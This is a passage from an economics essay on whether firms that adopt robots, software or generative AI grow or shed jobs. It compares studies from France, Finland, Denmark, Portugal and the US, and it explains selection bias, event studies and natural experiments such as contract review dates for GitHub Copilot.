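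Earlier overhiring probably accounts for some of the cuts in technology, the sector with the most layoffs in 2026. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the layoff count, says in Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) that some industries were correcting after the pandemic hiring boom. Overhiring seems less likely to explain the cuts at insurers, which announced a record 5,711 in November 2026, several years after the boom. That was more than in any month of the 2008 financial crisis.

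A layoff announcement alone doesn't show whether AI or lower demand led to the cuts, but the headcount identity suggests a way to check. If Salesforce handled as much work after its layoffs as before, its output per worker rose, and AI is a plausible reason. If the amount of work fell in proportion to the number of staff, lower demand is the better explanation.

### Employment law and ownership

Laws that make dismissal difficult limit what managers can choose. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with 250 jobs, in which firms can fill positions with AI at 70 percent of a person's wage. When firms could dismiss staff, AI reduced human employment by about 12 people. When dismissal was banned, human employment still fell by 5, because AI filled vacancies that people had applied for.

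The sizes follow from the simulation's assumptions, but real firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. In that case, employment protection would save the jobs of current staff but do little for people looking for their first job.

Country-level evidence is thin. Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated* summarises research by Albanesi and colleagues, who found that AI-enabled automation was associated with higher employment in most of the European countries they studied. The size of the association varied a lot between countries. Albanesi and colleagues suggest that employment protection, competition rules, education and the pace at which technology spreads may explain the variation, but they do not isolate the effect of any of these.

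Comparing Europe with the United States, where dismissal is generally easier, can't yet show how much dismissal law changes AI's effect on jobs, because the effect is too small to see in either place. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI adoption in the two and found no clear evidence that industries that adopted more AI gained or lost jobs.

Ownership could matter because owners want different things from a productivity gain. Venture capital funds usually back a start-up so that it will grow quickly, while shareholders in a mature company may prefer higher profits. *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%* (Ellison, 2026) describes a study of US firms' AI spending in which the heaviest spenders were more often venture-backed and were growing faster than other firms. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, which took part in the study, says that who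 funds a firm predicts its AI adoption better than its sector does.

This evidence supports a link between ownership and AI adoption, but not yet between ownership and whether firms use the gains to expand output or cut jobs. A venture-backed company that has just raised money would probably have hired people even without AI. To learn whether ownership affects that choice, economists would need to compare similar firms that adopted the same tools under different owners.

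### Whether strategy follows demand

Economists who hold the demand view can object that managers decide very little. In their view, a firm with more customers than it can serve pursues growth, a firm with falling sales cuts costs, and managers describe either response as a strategy. In the bookkeeping example, the owner builds a payroll service only because clients would pay for one. If this is generally so, the reasons executives give for investing in AI mostly reflect demand for their firms' products.

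A German survey partly supports the objection. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 manufacturing and information services firms in mid-2026 how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. They classed firms as growing if managers reported that revenue had risen in the latest quarter and would rise in the next, and as shrinking if it had fallen and would fall again.

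| Expected effect of AI on entry-level hiring | Shrinking firms | Other firms | Growing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 41.9% | 28.5% | about 40% |
| More hiring | – | 4.5% | 11.3% |

Shrinking firms were much more likely than the middle group to expect AI to reduce hiring, even after allowing for industry and firm size. Demand therefore seems to influence what managers plan to do with AI. Alternatively, managers of struggling firms may, like some chief executives, attribute a hiring freeze to AI when they would have imposed it anyway.

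About 40 percent of growing firms expect to hire less because of AI, nearly the same share as among shrinking firms. Few would if strategy simply followed sales, so the growing firms do not fit the objection so well. They were also more likely than the middle group to expect more hiring, although that difference could be due to chance once Rost and Stephany allowed for the number of comparisons they made. Growth seems to make firms more likely to change their hiring, but it does not determine whether they hire more or less. The pattern needs confirmation, because Rost and Stephany had not planned this analysis and there were only about 150 growing and 130 shrinking firms.

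Their main experiment shows that managers' choices also depend on the task. It asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity, and to rate how likely the firm would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. Half of the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and independent problem-solving. The second group was less willing to use AI, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Because the groups were random, the difference in tasks must have caused this gap, at least for this imagined decision.

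Managers gave different answers about the same imagined task. Those who often used AI themselves scored 0.39 points higher on willingness to use it instead of hiring a new employee, after controlling for industry, firm size and the number of AI applications the firm used. Personal experience may persuade managers that AI can do the work, or managers who already favour automation may be the first to try it. Either way, firms with similar tasks could make different hiring decisions because their managers differ.

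## Whether firms grow because they automate or automate because they grow

Most studies that follow individual firms, including the French and Spanish studies of competition, find that firms that buy robots go on to employ more people than other firms do. Economists who hold the demand or competition view can attribute this to the scale effect. But a firm with a full order book has more reason to buy machines and would probably have hired people without them, a problem economists call selection. Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that robot adopters are typically more productive than other firms and often already on a different trend. If selection explains the extra hiring, automation may be cutting jobs even at firms whose staff is growing.

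### A furniture maker with a full order book

Suppose a furniture maker employs 100 people, at $50,000 a year each, to make 50,000 chairs a year. Labour therefore costs $100 a chair. A robot would save $6 of that and cost $360,000 a year regardless of output. At 50,000 chairs it would save only $300,000 a year, so the firm doesn't use one.

A large retailer then starts to stock the chairs, and orders rise by 10 percent a year. By the second year the firm makes 60,500 chairs. The robot would now save $363,000, so the firm buys it. The saving barely covers the cost, so the firm can't cut its price, and the robot brings in no extra orders. A neighbouring firm with steady orders never reaches the scale at which a robot pays for itself.

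| Year | Chairs | Furniture maker's staff | Its staff if it had not bought the robot | Neighbour's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 55,000 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 (robot arrives) | 60,500 | 114 | 121 | 100 |
| 3 | 66,550 | 125 | 133 | 100 |

An economist who compares the two firms in year 3 finds that the one with the robot has 25 percent more staff, even though the robot has removed eight jobs. Nobody can observe the fourth column, so economists have to estimate it.

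An event study lines up adopters by the year they bought the machine and tracks the gap between them and other firms before and after. The furniture maker is already 10 percent ahead of its neighbour a year before the robot arrives. A gap that opens before adoption is called a pre-trend, and it is a sign that the neighbour is a poor guide to how the furniture maker would have fared without the robot. The furniture maker's own path is more informative, since its hiring slows from 10 percent a year to less than 4 percent when the robot arrives. But hiring would also have slowed if the retailer had cut its orders that year, so the event study alone cannot isolate the robot's effect.

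Another method uses an instrument, something that makes some firms more likely to automate but has no other connection with their sales or hiring. Suppose the government hands out robot vouchers by lottery, and 30 percent of the winners buy a robot, against 10 percent of the losers. If the winners end up with 1.2 percent fewer staff on average, that loss comes from the additional 20 percent of winners that bought a robot because of the voucher, so those firms must have lost about 6 percent of their staff on average (1.2 divided by 0.2). Differences in firms' orders do not bias this estimate, because the winners were chosen at random. The estimate would be wrong if the vouchers affected hiring in some other way, for example if winners could sell them and spend the money on wages.

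### French firms that imported robots

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) covers 57,110 French manufacturers with more than ten staff between 1994 and 2013. According to customs records, 859 of them imported an industrial robot. After its first import, a firm's sales were about 26 percent higher and its employment about 11 percent higher, relative to its own past and to other firms in the same narrow industry. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found almost the same employment difference, 10.9 percent, for robot buyers in France.

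In the study's model, as with the furniture maker, the cost of automating a task is largely fixed, while the saving grows with every unit sold. A rise in demand therefore leads a firm both to hire and to automate, which is why such a figure can mislead.

The event study fits this account. Relative to other firms, adopters' sales and employment were both about 9 percent lower five years before the first import than one year before it, so adopters were already growing faster than other firms. Five years after the import, their employment was not clearly higher than it had been the year before the import.

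Bonfiglioli and colleagues then looked for automation that demand had not caused. They measured each firm's exposure to robots using facts fixed at the start of the period.

1. They scored how replaceable each firm's workforce was in 1994, according to whether its occupations involved work that robots do, such as welding, painting or assembly. Unskilled industrial workers score 0.70, skilled industrial workers 0.38, and drivers and office staff zero. A firm with half its people in unskilled factory jobs and half in the office would score 0.35.
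2. They measured how well robots suited each industry by the value of the robots that the firm's competitors had already imported, as a share of their total capital.
3. They multiplied the two, because neither is enough alone. A firm full of welders cannot automate if nobody makes a suitable robot, and a suitable robot is no use to a firm of designers.

The method first compares job losses at car-parts makers with many replaceable workers to job losses at those with few. It then tests whether that gap is wider than the same gap among winemakers, because making car parts suits robots and winemakers have little use for them. A boom in car parts cancels out in the first comparison because it benefits both kinds of parts maker, and a general decline in manual work cancels out in the second because it affects both industries.

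This comparison reverses the result for jobs. Firms with more exposure were more likely to start importing robots, and their value added per worker grew faster, but their employment fell relative to that of less exposed firms. A typical parts maker lost about 0.3 percent of its jobs a year relative to a typical winemaker, or nearly 6 percent over the whole period. Sales rose slightly more at exposed firms, and job losses tended to be smaller where customers switched more readily between products, as the demand view predicts, but both differences could be due to chance.

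In an appendix, Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate how much selection matters and find that adopters' employment grew by about 2.4 percentage points a year more than other firms'. They divide this difference into a 2.8-point fall from the adoption that exposure predicts and a 5.25-point rise that they attribute to demand.

The division is much less certain than the change of sign. Exposure accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in which firms adopted robots. The other 95 percent includes demand and every other reason for buying a robot, such as ambitious managers or cheap credit. The calculation also treats exposure as an instrument, like the lottery, and divides its effect on jobs by its effect on robot imports. Taken literally, the result means that a firm pushed into importing robots would lose about 42 percent of its staff every year, which is hard to believe.

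Exposed firms that never imported a robot lost jobs at the same rate as the full sample, so exposure must affect jobs in some way other than through imported robots. These firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, whose sales do not appear in customs records. Alternatively, exposure may reflect some other problem at factories with a lot of assembly work, such as production moving abroad. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues allowed for imports and exports in an industry affecting firms with replaceable workers differently, the estimated job loss grew by almost half, which makes foreign trade a less likely explanation.

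Two other checks gave weaker results. When the researchers widened the definition of robots to include other machines for lifting, loading and welding, the estimated job loss halved and could be due to chance. They see this as consistent with Aghion and colleagues' finding that general machinery tends to add jobs. When they replaced the French robot data with American data for 13 broad sectors, they found no clear effect on jobs. The French evidence that growth comes before robots is strong, but the evidence that robots then cut jobs is only moderately good.

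### Adopters in Denmark, Canada, the Netherlands and Portugal

Bonfiglioli and colleagues point out that several well-known studies of robot adopters, including those on Denmark and Canada, did not use differences in adoption caused by factors outside the firm. Some of those studies' findings are still informative, because selection would have biased them in the opposite direction.

Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked Danish records of workers, firms and robots. Among the adopters that Humlum identified from customs records, 70.6 percent invested in a single year, and they spent $311,000 on average. This concentration gives an event study a clear date for comparing firms before and after adoption, although a firm may choose that date because it expects a busy year.

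Danish firms that adopted robots expanded output, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. The rise in output could reflect selection, since growing firms buy robots. The layoffs are harder to explain that way, because a firm with more orders and no new machines would have needed more production workers.

The Canadian evidence has a similar split. Statistics Canada describes a dataset of 3,085 businesses that imported robots, more than half of which seemed to use them in production. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, combined this dataset with company records for 2000 to 2016. Adopters had 15 percent more staff than other companies in their industry, according to IT World Canada's *Robots may replace managers in several industries, according to new study*. Adopters added high-skilled and low-skilled workers but employed fewer managers.

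Dixon and colleagues found that Canadian firms bought robots mainly to improve quality rather than to reduce labour costs. That could explain why adopters grew, but the 15 percent gap between adopters and other firms could also arise because growing firms are more likely to buy robots. In France, an 11 percent gap appeared alongside evidence that exposure to robots cut jobs. The fall in the number of managers and the Danish layoffs are stronger evidence that robots caused a change.

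*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge) follows workers rather than firms. It uses Dutch records of what private non-financial firms paid outside suppliers for automation from 2000 to 2016. When a firm's spending jumped, the study compares its existing workers with those at similar firms that automated later. This reduces selection bias, because both groups of firms eventually chose to automate. Workers at the automating firms became more likely to leave, and over five years they lost, in total, about a tenth of one year's earnings.

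Bonfiglioli and colleagues consider the Dutch result consistent with theirs. But the Dutch study, though good evidence of displacement, does not show whether the firms produced more or ended up smaller, since a firm that loses five people and hires seven has still grown.

Firm size may explain some of the disagreement between countries. *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025) is an event study of large, one-off imports of automation equipment in Portugal. Small firms added jobs after the purchase and larger firms cut them, across many industries and types of equipment. A single new customer can double a small firm's orders and lead it both to hire and to buy equipment, so the study may exaggerate the jobs gained from automation at small firms. This kind of selection cannot easily explain the job losses at larger firms.

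The Portuguese gains went mainly to less educated manual workers, while Danish adopters replaced production workers with technical staff. The two studies measure different equipment, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, but neither is a reliable guide to who gains in other countries.

### Finnish firms that applied for machinery grants

Comparing only firms that want to invest is a more direct way to deal with selection. In Finland, regional government offices pay part of the cost of new machines, typically with a grant of about €100,000. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) uses data from 1994 to 2018 to compare 1,885 firms that won such grants with 146 that applied and were refused. Most were small manufacturers of specialised parts, buying computer-controlled cutting machines, welding robots and similar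 equipment.

Officials rejected applications for reasons such as a shortage of funds that year, a missed deadline or the applicant belonging to a larger company. Hirvonen and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the officials' written evaluations of each project to predict each firm's chance of winning, and controlled for that chance when comparing winners with losers. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before they applied, so this study did not have the pre-trend that complicated the French one.

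| Outcome two to five years after applying | Winners relative to losers |
|---|---|
| Employment | +23% |
| Revenue | +31% to +33% |
| Revenue per worker | no clear change |
| Average wage | no clear change |
| Production workers' share of staff | no clear change |

Winning also led firms to spend about €100,000 more on machinery in the first three years. Comparing the winners with similar firms that had never applied gave almost the same gain in employment, 22 percent.

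The losers also had plans to invest, so the results can't be explained simply by differences between firms that plan to invest and firms that don't. But officials preferred projects that they expected to make a difference, so winners may have had better plans. There were also few losers, and they averaged about 10 people, little more than half the winners' size.

Firms that requested larger grants were probably planning larger expansions. When Hirvonen and colleagues allowed for the amount requested, the winners' extra spending on machinery fell to about €41,000, a difference that could be due to chance, but their gain in employment was still 21 percent. Machines may therefore not account for all the extra jobs. The money itself could have helped firms to hire, though Hirvonen and colleagues found no larger effects among the firms most likely to be short of credit.

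Hirvonen and colleagues also did not measure what happened to rival firms. Officials sometimes turned down projects that would have harmed local competitors, so the winners may be less likely than typical adopters to take business from rivals.

### Software and early AI

Office software and AI raise the same problem as robots, since a growing company is also more likely to order a new computer system. Bessen and Righi (*Shocking Technology*, 2019) studied large investments in custom software, which they call "IT shocks". They compared changes at firms that made such an investment with changes over the same period at firms that did not. Revenue rose by about 10% after the investment, and employment rose by less.

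Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, found the same pattern in US Census Bureau data. Firms that used information technology more intensively grew in both sales and employment, but sales grew more, so labour's share of income fell. The paper's instrumental-variable estimates suggest that the technology probably caused at least part of the growth. To that extent, software added more jobs at these firms by expanding output than it displaced.

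In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured US companies' investment in AI between 2010 and 2018, before chatbots arrived, by the share of employees whose CVs showed AI skills. If a company's share rose by one standard deviation more than another's, a typical difference between companies, its sales and employment both grew by roughly a fifth more over the period. Sales per worker did not clearly change.

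Successful companies can afford to hire more AI specialists, so a correlation between AI hiring and growth doesn't show which caused the other. To address this, Babina and colleagues used an instrument based on where companies had long recruited. Companies with ties to universities that happened to be strong in AI research could hire specialists more easily once AI skills became commercially valuable. The growth results held with this instrument.

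The instrument removes the most obvious form of selection, in which a good year gives a company the money to hire an AI team. It fails if companies with ties to research universities would have grown faster in the 2010s for other reasons, such as better scientists in general. The result also concerns companies that hired specialists to build their own AI systems, so it is weak evidence about the growth of firms that buy chatbot subscriptions for their clerks.

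### New products or fewer workers

Babina and colleagues find that firms investing in AI grow mainly through new products, as measured by trademarks and patents. In the Finnish study, Hirvonen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about machinery. They classified what applicants planned to do with their machines, and 91 percent of projects involved new products, new markets, changing demand or growth. In a separate survey, only 20 percent of the firms rated lower labour costs as a very important reason to innovate.

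One firm in the study makes pistons for large industrial engines. It bought a computer-controlled cutting machine and a robot arm, which let it make a better piston. Its managers explained that "with the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons". The firm had few customers for each type of piston, so making the old type more cheaply would not have brought in many more orders. The better piston did bring in many more orders, and the firm hired more staff.

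Winners' other results suggest that the piston maker was typical. Winners were more likely than losers to start exporting, and they introduced more products and spent more on marketing. In a survey of 217 of the firms, winners' prices rose by about 31 percent more than losers' prices. If winners had used their machines to make the same goods more cheaply, we would expect them to have higher revenue per worker than losers and perhaps lower prices, but they had neither.

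Hirvonen and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for the two kinds of project, comparing winners with similar firms that had never applied.

| | Projects to make new kinds of output or expand | Projects to make the same output more efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Winning firms | 1,023 | 99 |
| Extra spending on machinery | €143,000 | €78,000 |
| Revenue | +26% | +8% (could be due to chance) |
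| Employment | +21% | +9% (could be due to chance) |

The table fits the idea that the purpose of automation matters, but it is weak evidence for it. The second group has only 99 firms, so the difference between 21 and 9 percent could be due to chance. Those firms also spent much less on machinery. For each €100,000 of extra spending, employment rose by similar amounts in the two groups, about 15 percent in the first and 12 percent in the second.

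Sorting firms into these categories also reintroduces selection bias. The first group includes firms that bought a machine because their orders were rising, along with firms that had invented something. That group may have grown faster because it contains the firms that were growing anyway, and comparing it with firms that never applied does not correct for this.

The type of manufacturing may explain why the Finnish and French results differ. Producers of cement, steel and other standard goods compete mainly on cost, and their production runs are long enough to recover the expense of automating each step. Small-batch manufacturers change their products too often to recover it. One Finnish firm told Hirvonen and colleagues that it could automate its assembly line but would then have to commit to a fixed set of parts, which its customers would not accept. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that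 their findings may not apply to standard goods or high-volume assembly.

The French exposure measure, by contrast, is highest at firms with many assemblers and welders in industries that already used robots, where a robot is most likely to take over an existing task. Half of the French robot importers had more than 190 staff, while half of the Finnish applicants had fewer than eight. Each result could therefore be right for the firms it covers, and the Portuguese difference between small and large firms is consistent with this.

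A firm's purpose in adopting AI is still hard to separate from its growth prospects. Baslandze and colleagues also found job losses more evident at US firms that adopted AI to save labour, but a firm's aims may reflect the demand it expects. The evidence that product-focused adopters add more jobs is fairly consistent across countries and technologies, but none of these studies can measure how many of those jobs come from the firm's purpose and how many from the prospects that made that purpose attractive.

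## Why studies of generative AI adopters disagree

Most firms began using generative AI only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so studies of it cover two or three years, compared with a decade or more for robots. As with robots, growing firms are more likely to adopt it, so selection is a problem. Four teams of researchers have matched evidence of which employers adopted generative AI with monthly staff records, and their results conflict.

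*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) tracked 21,559 US firms through their payments to AI vendors. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used an official survey of Danish firms. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers on whether their employers encouraged them to use chatbots.

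| Adopters | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that paid AI vendors | Similar firms that adopted later | Headcount +10.2% at heavy spenders, averaged over the two years after adoption; no clear change at light spenders |
| Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Firms without AI, with each firm measured against its own earlier trend | Headcount −11% by late 2025, all of it at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff |
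| Multinationals that bought Copilot | Firms whose software contract came up for review later | Technical hiring −29%; no clear change in technical headcount |
| Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots | Workplaces that did not | No change in total hours larger than 2% by the end of 2024 |

### What counts as an adopter

Kharazian and Stevens work at the payments company Ramp, so they could see what each customer paid and to whom. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row. This rule leaves out one-off experiments, but it also misses firms whose staff use free chatbots. They ranked adopters by AI spending per employee over those three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, averaged $33.67 a month per employee, and the rest averaged $2.78.

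This ranking sorts firms by size as well as by use. A five-person firm that just reaches the $100 monthly threshold spends $20 per employee, while a 200-person firm would have to spend $4,000 a month to match it. Heavy spenders had 27 staff on average and light spenders had 193.

Bonin and colleagues, economists at Denmark's central bank, used a survey of firms' use of technology. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the Danish data show which firms first used AI in 2023. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent that year to 43 percent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) now reports 59 percent. The survey counts a firm where one person drafts adverts with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised its accounts department around AI. About half of the adopters said that AI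 had not yet been profitable.

Raymond and Dillon counted a firm as an adopter from the first month it held a licence for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions inside a programmer's editor. Adopters generally bought licences for most of their technical staff, so this measure captures fairly serious use, though of only one tool.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, software developers and teachers. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and Humlum and Vestergaard treated these as the adopters.

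But many people use chatbots without encouragement. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily, compared with 76 and 18 percent where employers encouraged use but did no more. If daily use cut the time a worker needs for the same work by 10 percent, the 11 daily users that encouragement adds per 100 workers would reduce the staff needed by only about 1 percent. The study can detect only changes larger than about 2 percent.

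In workplaces that also provided their own chatbot and trained their staff, a larger share of workers, 28 percent, used chatbots daily, but employment still did not detectably change. The study therefore rules out large job losses or gains from this kind of chatbot use. One reason may be that 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, some of them new, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

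### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon have the best method for separating AI's effect from firms' growth. Every firm in their sample already used GitHub to manage its code before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. At large firms, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve software before programmers can install it. They already review the GitHub contract with its sales staff on a set date, usually once a year. Adding a new product at that review is easier than starting a separate approval process, and the contracts had set the 2023 review dates before Copilot went on sale.

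The review dates therefore work like the lottery for robot vouchers in the previous section. A bank whose review was in February 2023 is likely to buy Copilot sooner than a similar bank whose review was in November, for a reason unrelated to how many programmers it wants.

A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Dividing this fall by the share of firms that the review led to adopt, as in the voucher example, and compounding exactly gives a cut of about 34 percent in those firms' monthly technical hiring. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 percent, a fall from about 55 technical hires to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not clearly change.

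The division also widens the margin of error around the 29 percent, which runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The 7.6 percent fall is more certain because it comes from comparing firms by their review dates, without the division.

The method would mislead if reviews affected hiring in some other way, for instance if firms set their hiring budgets at the same time. Raymond and Dillon checked this in three ways:

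- Reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring.
- Hiring of accountants, whom a general hiring freeze would also have affected, did not fall after the 2023 reviews.
- Technical hiring fell gradually, mostly in the third and fourth quarters after the review, whereas a budget decision would probably have affected it sooner.

Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but allowing for different trends by firm size and industry barely changed the results.

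Hiring can fall a lot while headcount barely changes. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month. If it hired 7.6 percent fewer, it would have about 16 fewer technical staff after a year, or 2 percent of the total. The measured fall in technical headcount was 1.6 percent, which could be due to chance, and departures did not clearly rise.

### Opposite answers from the same firms

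Raymond and Dillon also analysed their firms with the simpler comparisons that many researchers use, and the answers depended on what they counted.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters before and after buying Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | −7.6% | −1.6% (could be due to chance) |

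Simple comparisons make Copilot seem to cut jobs if one counts hires and create them if one counts staff. This is because firms that later bought Copilot hired unusually many technical workers in 2021, then slowed their hiring during 2022, before businesses could buy Copilot. Their hiring after 2022 therefore looks low compared with the boom, while their headcount looks high because the people hired in the boom still work there. Looking only at headcount would credit Copilot with jobs filled before firms could buy it.

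A similar reversal can happen with headcount alone, depending on whether a researcher compares an adopter with another firm or with its own past. The table shows two made-up firms that each have 100 staff at the start of 2023.

| | Adopter | Firm without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in 2021 and 2022 | 8% | 2% |
| Annual growth in 2023 and 2024 | 5% | 2% |
| Staff at the end of 2024 | 110 | 104 |
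| Staff if the earlier growth had continued | 117 | 104 |

The adopter has 6 percent more staff than the other firm, but about 5.5 percent fewer than its own trend implied. If its growth would have slowed to 5 percent anyway, AI had no effect.

Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters' headcount with that of other firms, while Bonin and colleagues compare it with each firm's own trend. This difference in method probably explains some of the conflict between the American and Danish results.

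### Why the American figure is probably too high

The typical heavy spender on AI grew its staff by 8.9 percent in the year before adopting it, while the typical firm that never adopted grew its staff by 1.6 percent. Kharazian and colleagues therefore gave little weight to firms that never adopted. They compared heavy spenders with firms in the same sector that would become heavy spenders later, whose earlier growth was more similar. The two groups still differed by more than chance would usually produce in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption.

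This comparison cannot account for events that lead a firm both to adopt AI and to hire. Suppose investors put $5 million into a start-up, which buys AI tools that month and doubles its staff over the next two years. A similar start-up grows slowly until it raises money and buys AI tools a year later. The comparison would attribute the first firm's extra hiring to AI, although the investors paid for it. An event study would not reveal the problem, because the two firms would have looked alike before adoption. In the sample, 34 percent of adopters had venture capital backing, against 9.5 percent of the firms that never adopted.

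The gap between heavy spenders and later adopters grew from 2 percent after three months to 7 percent after six, 21 percent after a year and 32 percent after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues suggest the gap grew because firms need time to learn how to use AI well. But a start-up that hires steadily after raising money would show much the same pattern.

The sums involved also make a large effect of AI on headcount hard to believe. A heavy spender with 27 staff pays about $11,000 a year for AI. A 10.2 percent rise in headcount would add nearly three people, at a cost of about $350,000 a year at the group's average salary. AI could bring in that much new business, and firms do spend more on it over time, but a new product or a funding round seems more likely to have paid for most of the hiring.

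In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than this design can support. The post's advice that young people should prefer an employer that uses AI is easier to defend, because a growing firm is a good place to look for work regardless of why it is growing.

### Why the Danish figure may also be too high

Bonin and colleagues extended each firm's headcount trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later fell below it. They compared adopters' shortfalls with those of firms in the same industry that did not use AI. Adopters were about 6 percent further below their trend after two years and 11 percent by late 2025.

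The firms that later bought Copilot had a hiring boom in 2021. If Danish adopters did too, their trend line is too steep, and they would have fallen below it without AI. Adopters and other firms followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because a line fitted to 2021 and 2022 will fit those years whatever happens next. The gap then widened at a steady rate, which could be due to either a trend line that was too steep or AI that permanently slowed hiring. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as part of the same plan.

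Some of the evidence points to AI. Adopters' employment fell about 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, and about 7 percent below trend in others. It also fell more among young university graduates. The 7 percent fall could be a rough measure of a slowdown unrelated to AI, because AI is less able to do those jobs. But a firm that needs fewer analysts may also need fewer receptionists, so AI could have caused part of that fall too.

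Another check supports the finding. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Danish firms and those with better digital systems were more likely to adopt. *Prompting Change*, an earlier version of the study by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, presented in June 2026, put the two-year shortfall at about 8 percent. The shortfall grew to about 14 percent when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters in size, pay and hours. Visible differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain it, although the weighting cannot correct a trend line that is too steep.

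The Copilot results make an effect on exposed jobs in Denmark more plausible. A multinational that makes 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55 has 64 fewer people after a year, or about 8 percent of its technical staff. The true shortfall would be a little smaller, because fewer people leave a smaller workforce. If hiring stayed that low for almost three years, the shortfall could approach the 25 percent that Bonin and colleagues found. This assumes that the effect lasts, but Raymond and Dillon measured it for only a year.

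### Size and sector

The shortfall in Denmark came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment fell about 15 percent below its trend. Larger adopters kept to their employment trend but shifted staff from occupations exposed to AI to others, so AI may have changed the jobs they offered without changing how many people they employed.

Evidence on larger firms elsewhere is similar. Firms in the Copilot study averaged 8,284 staff, only about an eighth of them technical workers, so even a large cut in technical hiring would barely change total headcount. Firms that spent little on AI in the American study had no clear change in headcount either. Aldasoro and colleagues found no job losses from AI at European firms.

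The studies therefore disagree mainly about small firms. Size cannot explain the disagreement, because heavy spenders in the United States grew despite being even smaller than many of the Danish firms that lost ground.

Sector explains more of the difference. About 64 percent of the heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services. Kharazian and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each sector and found a clearly positive one only in information, which includes software and media companies, at 13.4 percent. The effect in professional services was about 7 percent and could be due to chance. In the other sectors, it was close to zero or too uncertain to interpret. The 10.2 percent estimate therefore mostly reflects young technology companies. The Danish survey covers a much wider range of firms, whose customers may not want much more of what they sell.

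Bonin and colleagues' findings on small Danish firms fit this explanation. Relative to their earlier trends, the fastest-growing adopters did about as well as the fastest-growing firms without AI. The shortfall was among adopters with middling or weaker growth. A sample of start-ups contains many fast-growing firms, so we should not expect AI to reduce their headcount much. But the fast-growing Danish adopters only kept pace with similar firms without AI, whereas the heavy spenders pulled ahead.

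Sector alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because a quarter of the firms in the Copilot study were in information technology and hiring still fell. Those firms were 47 years old on average. Raymond and Dillon suggest that younger and smaller firms might respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring more programmers. If so, the results for start-ups and for established companies could both be right.

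### Online profiles and payroll records

Bonin and colleagues, like Humlum and Vestergaard, used Danish payroll records, which cover every job in the country. Kharazian and colleagues, like Raymond and Dillon, used data from Revelio Labs, a company that reconstructs employment histories from online professional profiles. Lisa Simon, a co-author of the American study, is Revelio's chief economist.

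Profiles are less reliable, since some people have none and others forget to update theirs when they change jobs. Raymond and Dillon compared Revelio's figures with the headcounts that about a fifth of the firms in their sample report to US regulators. The correlation between the two sources was 0.76 for firm size and 0.58 for yearly changes in size, so the changes in one source account for only about a third of the variation in the other.

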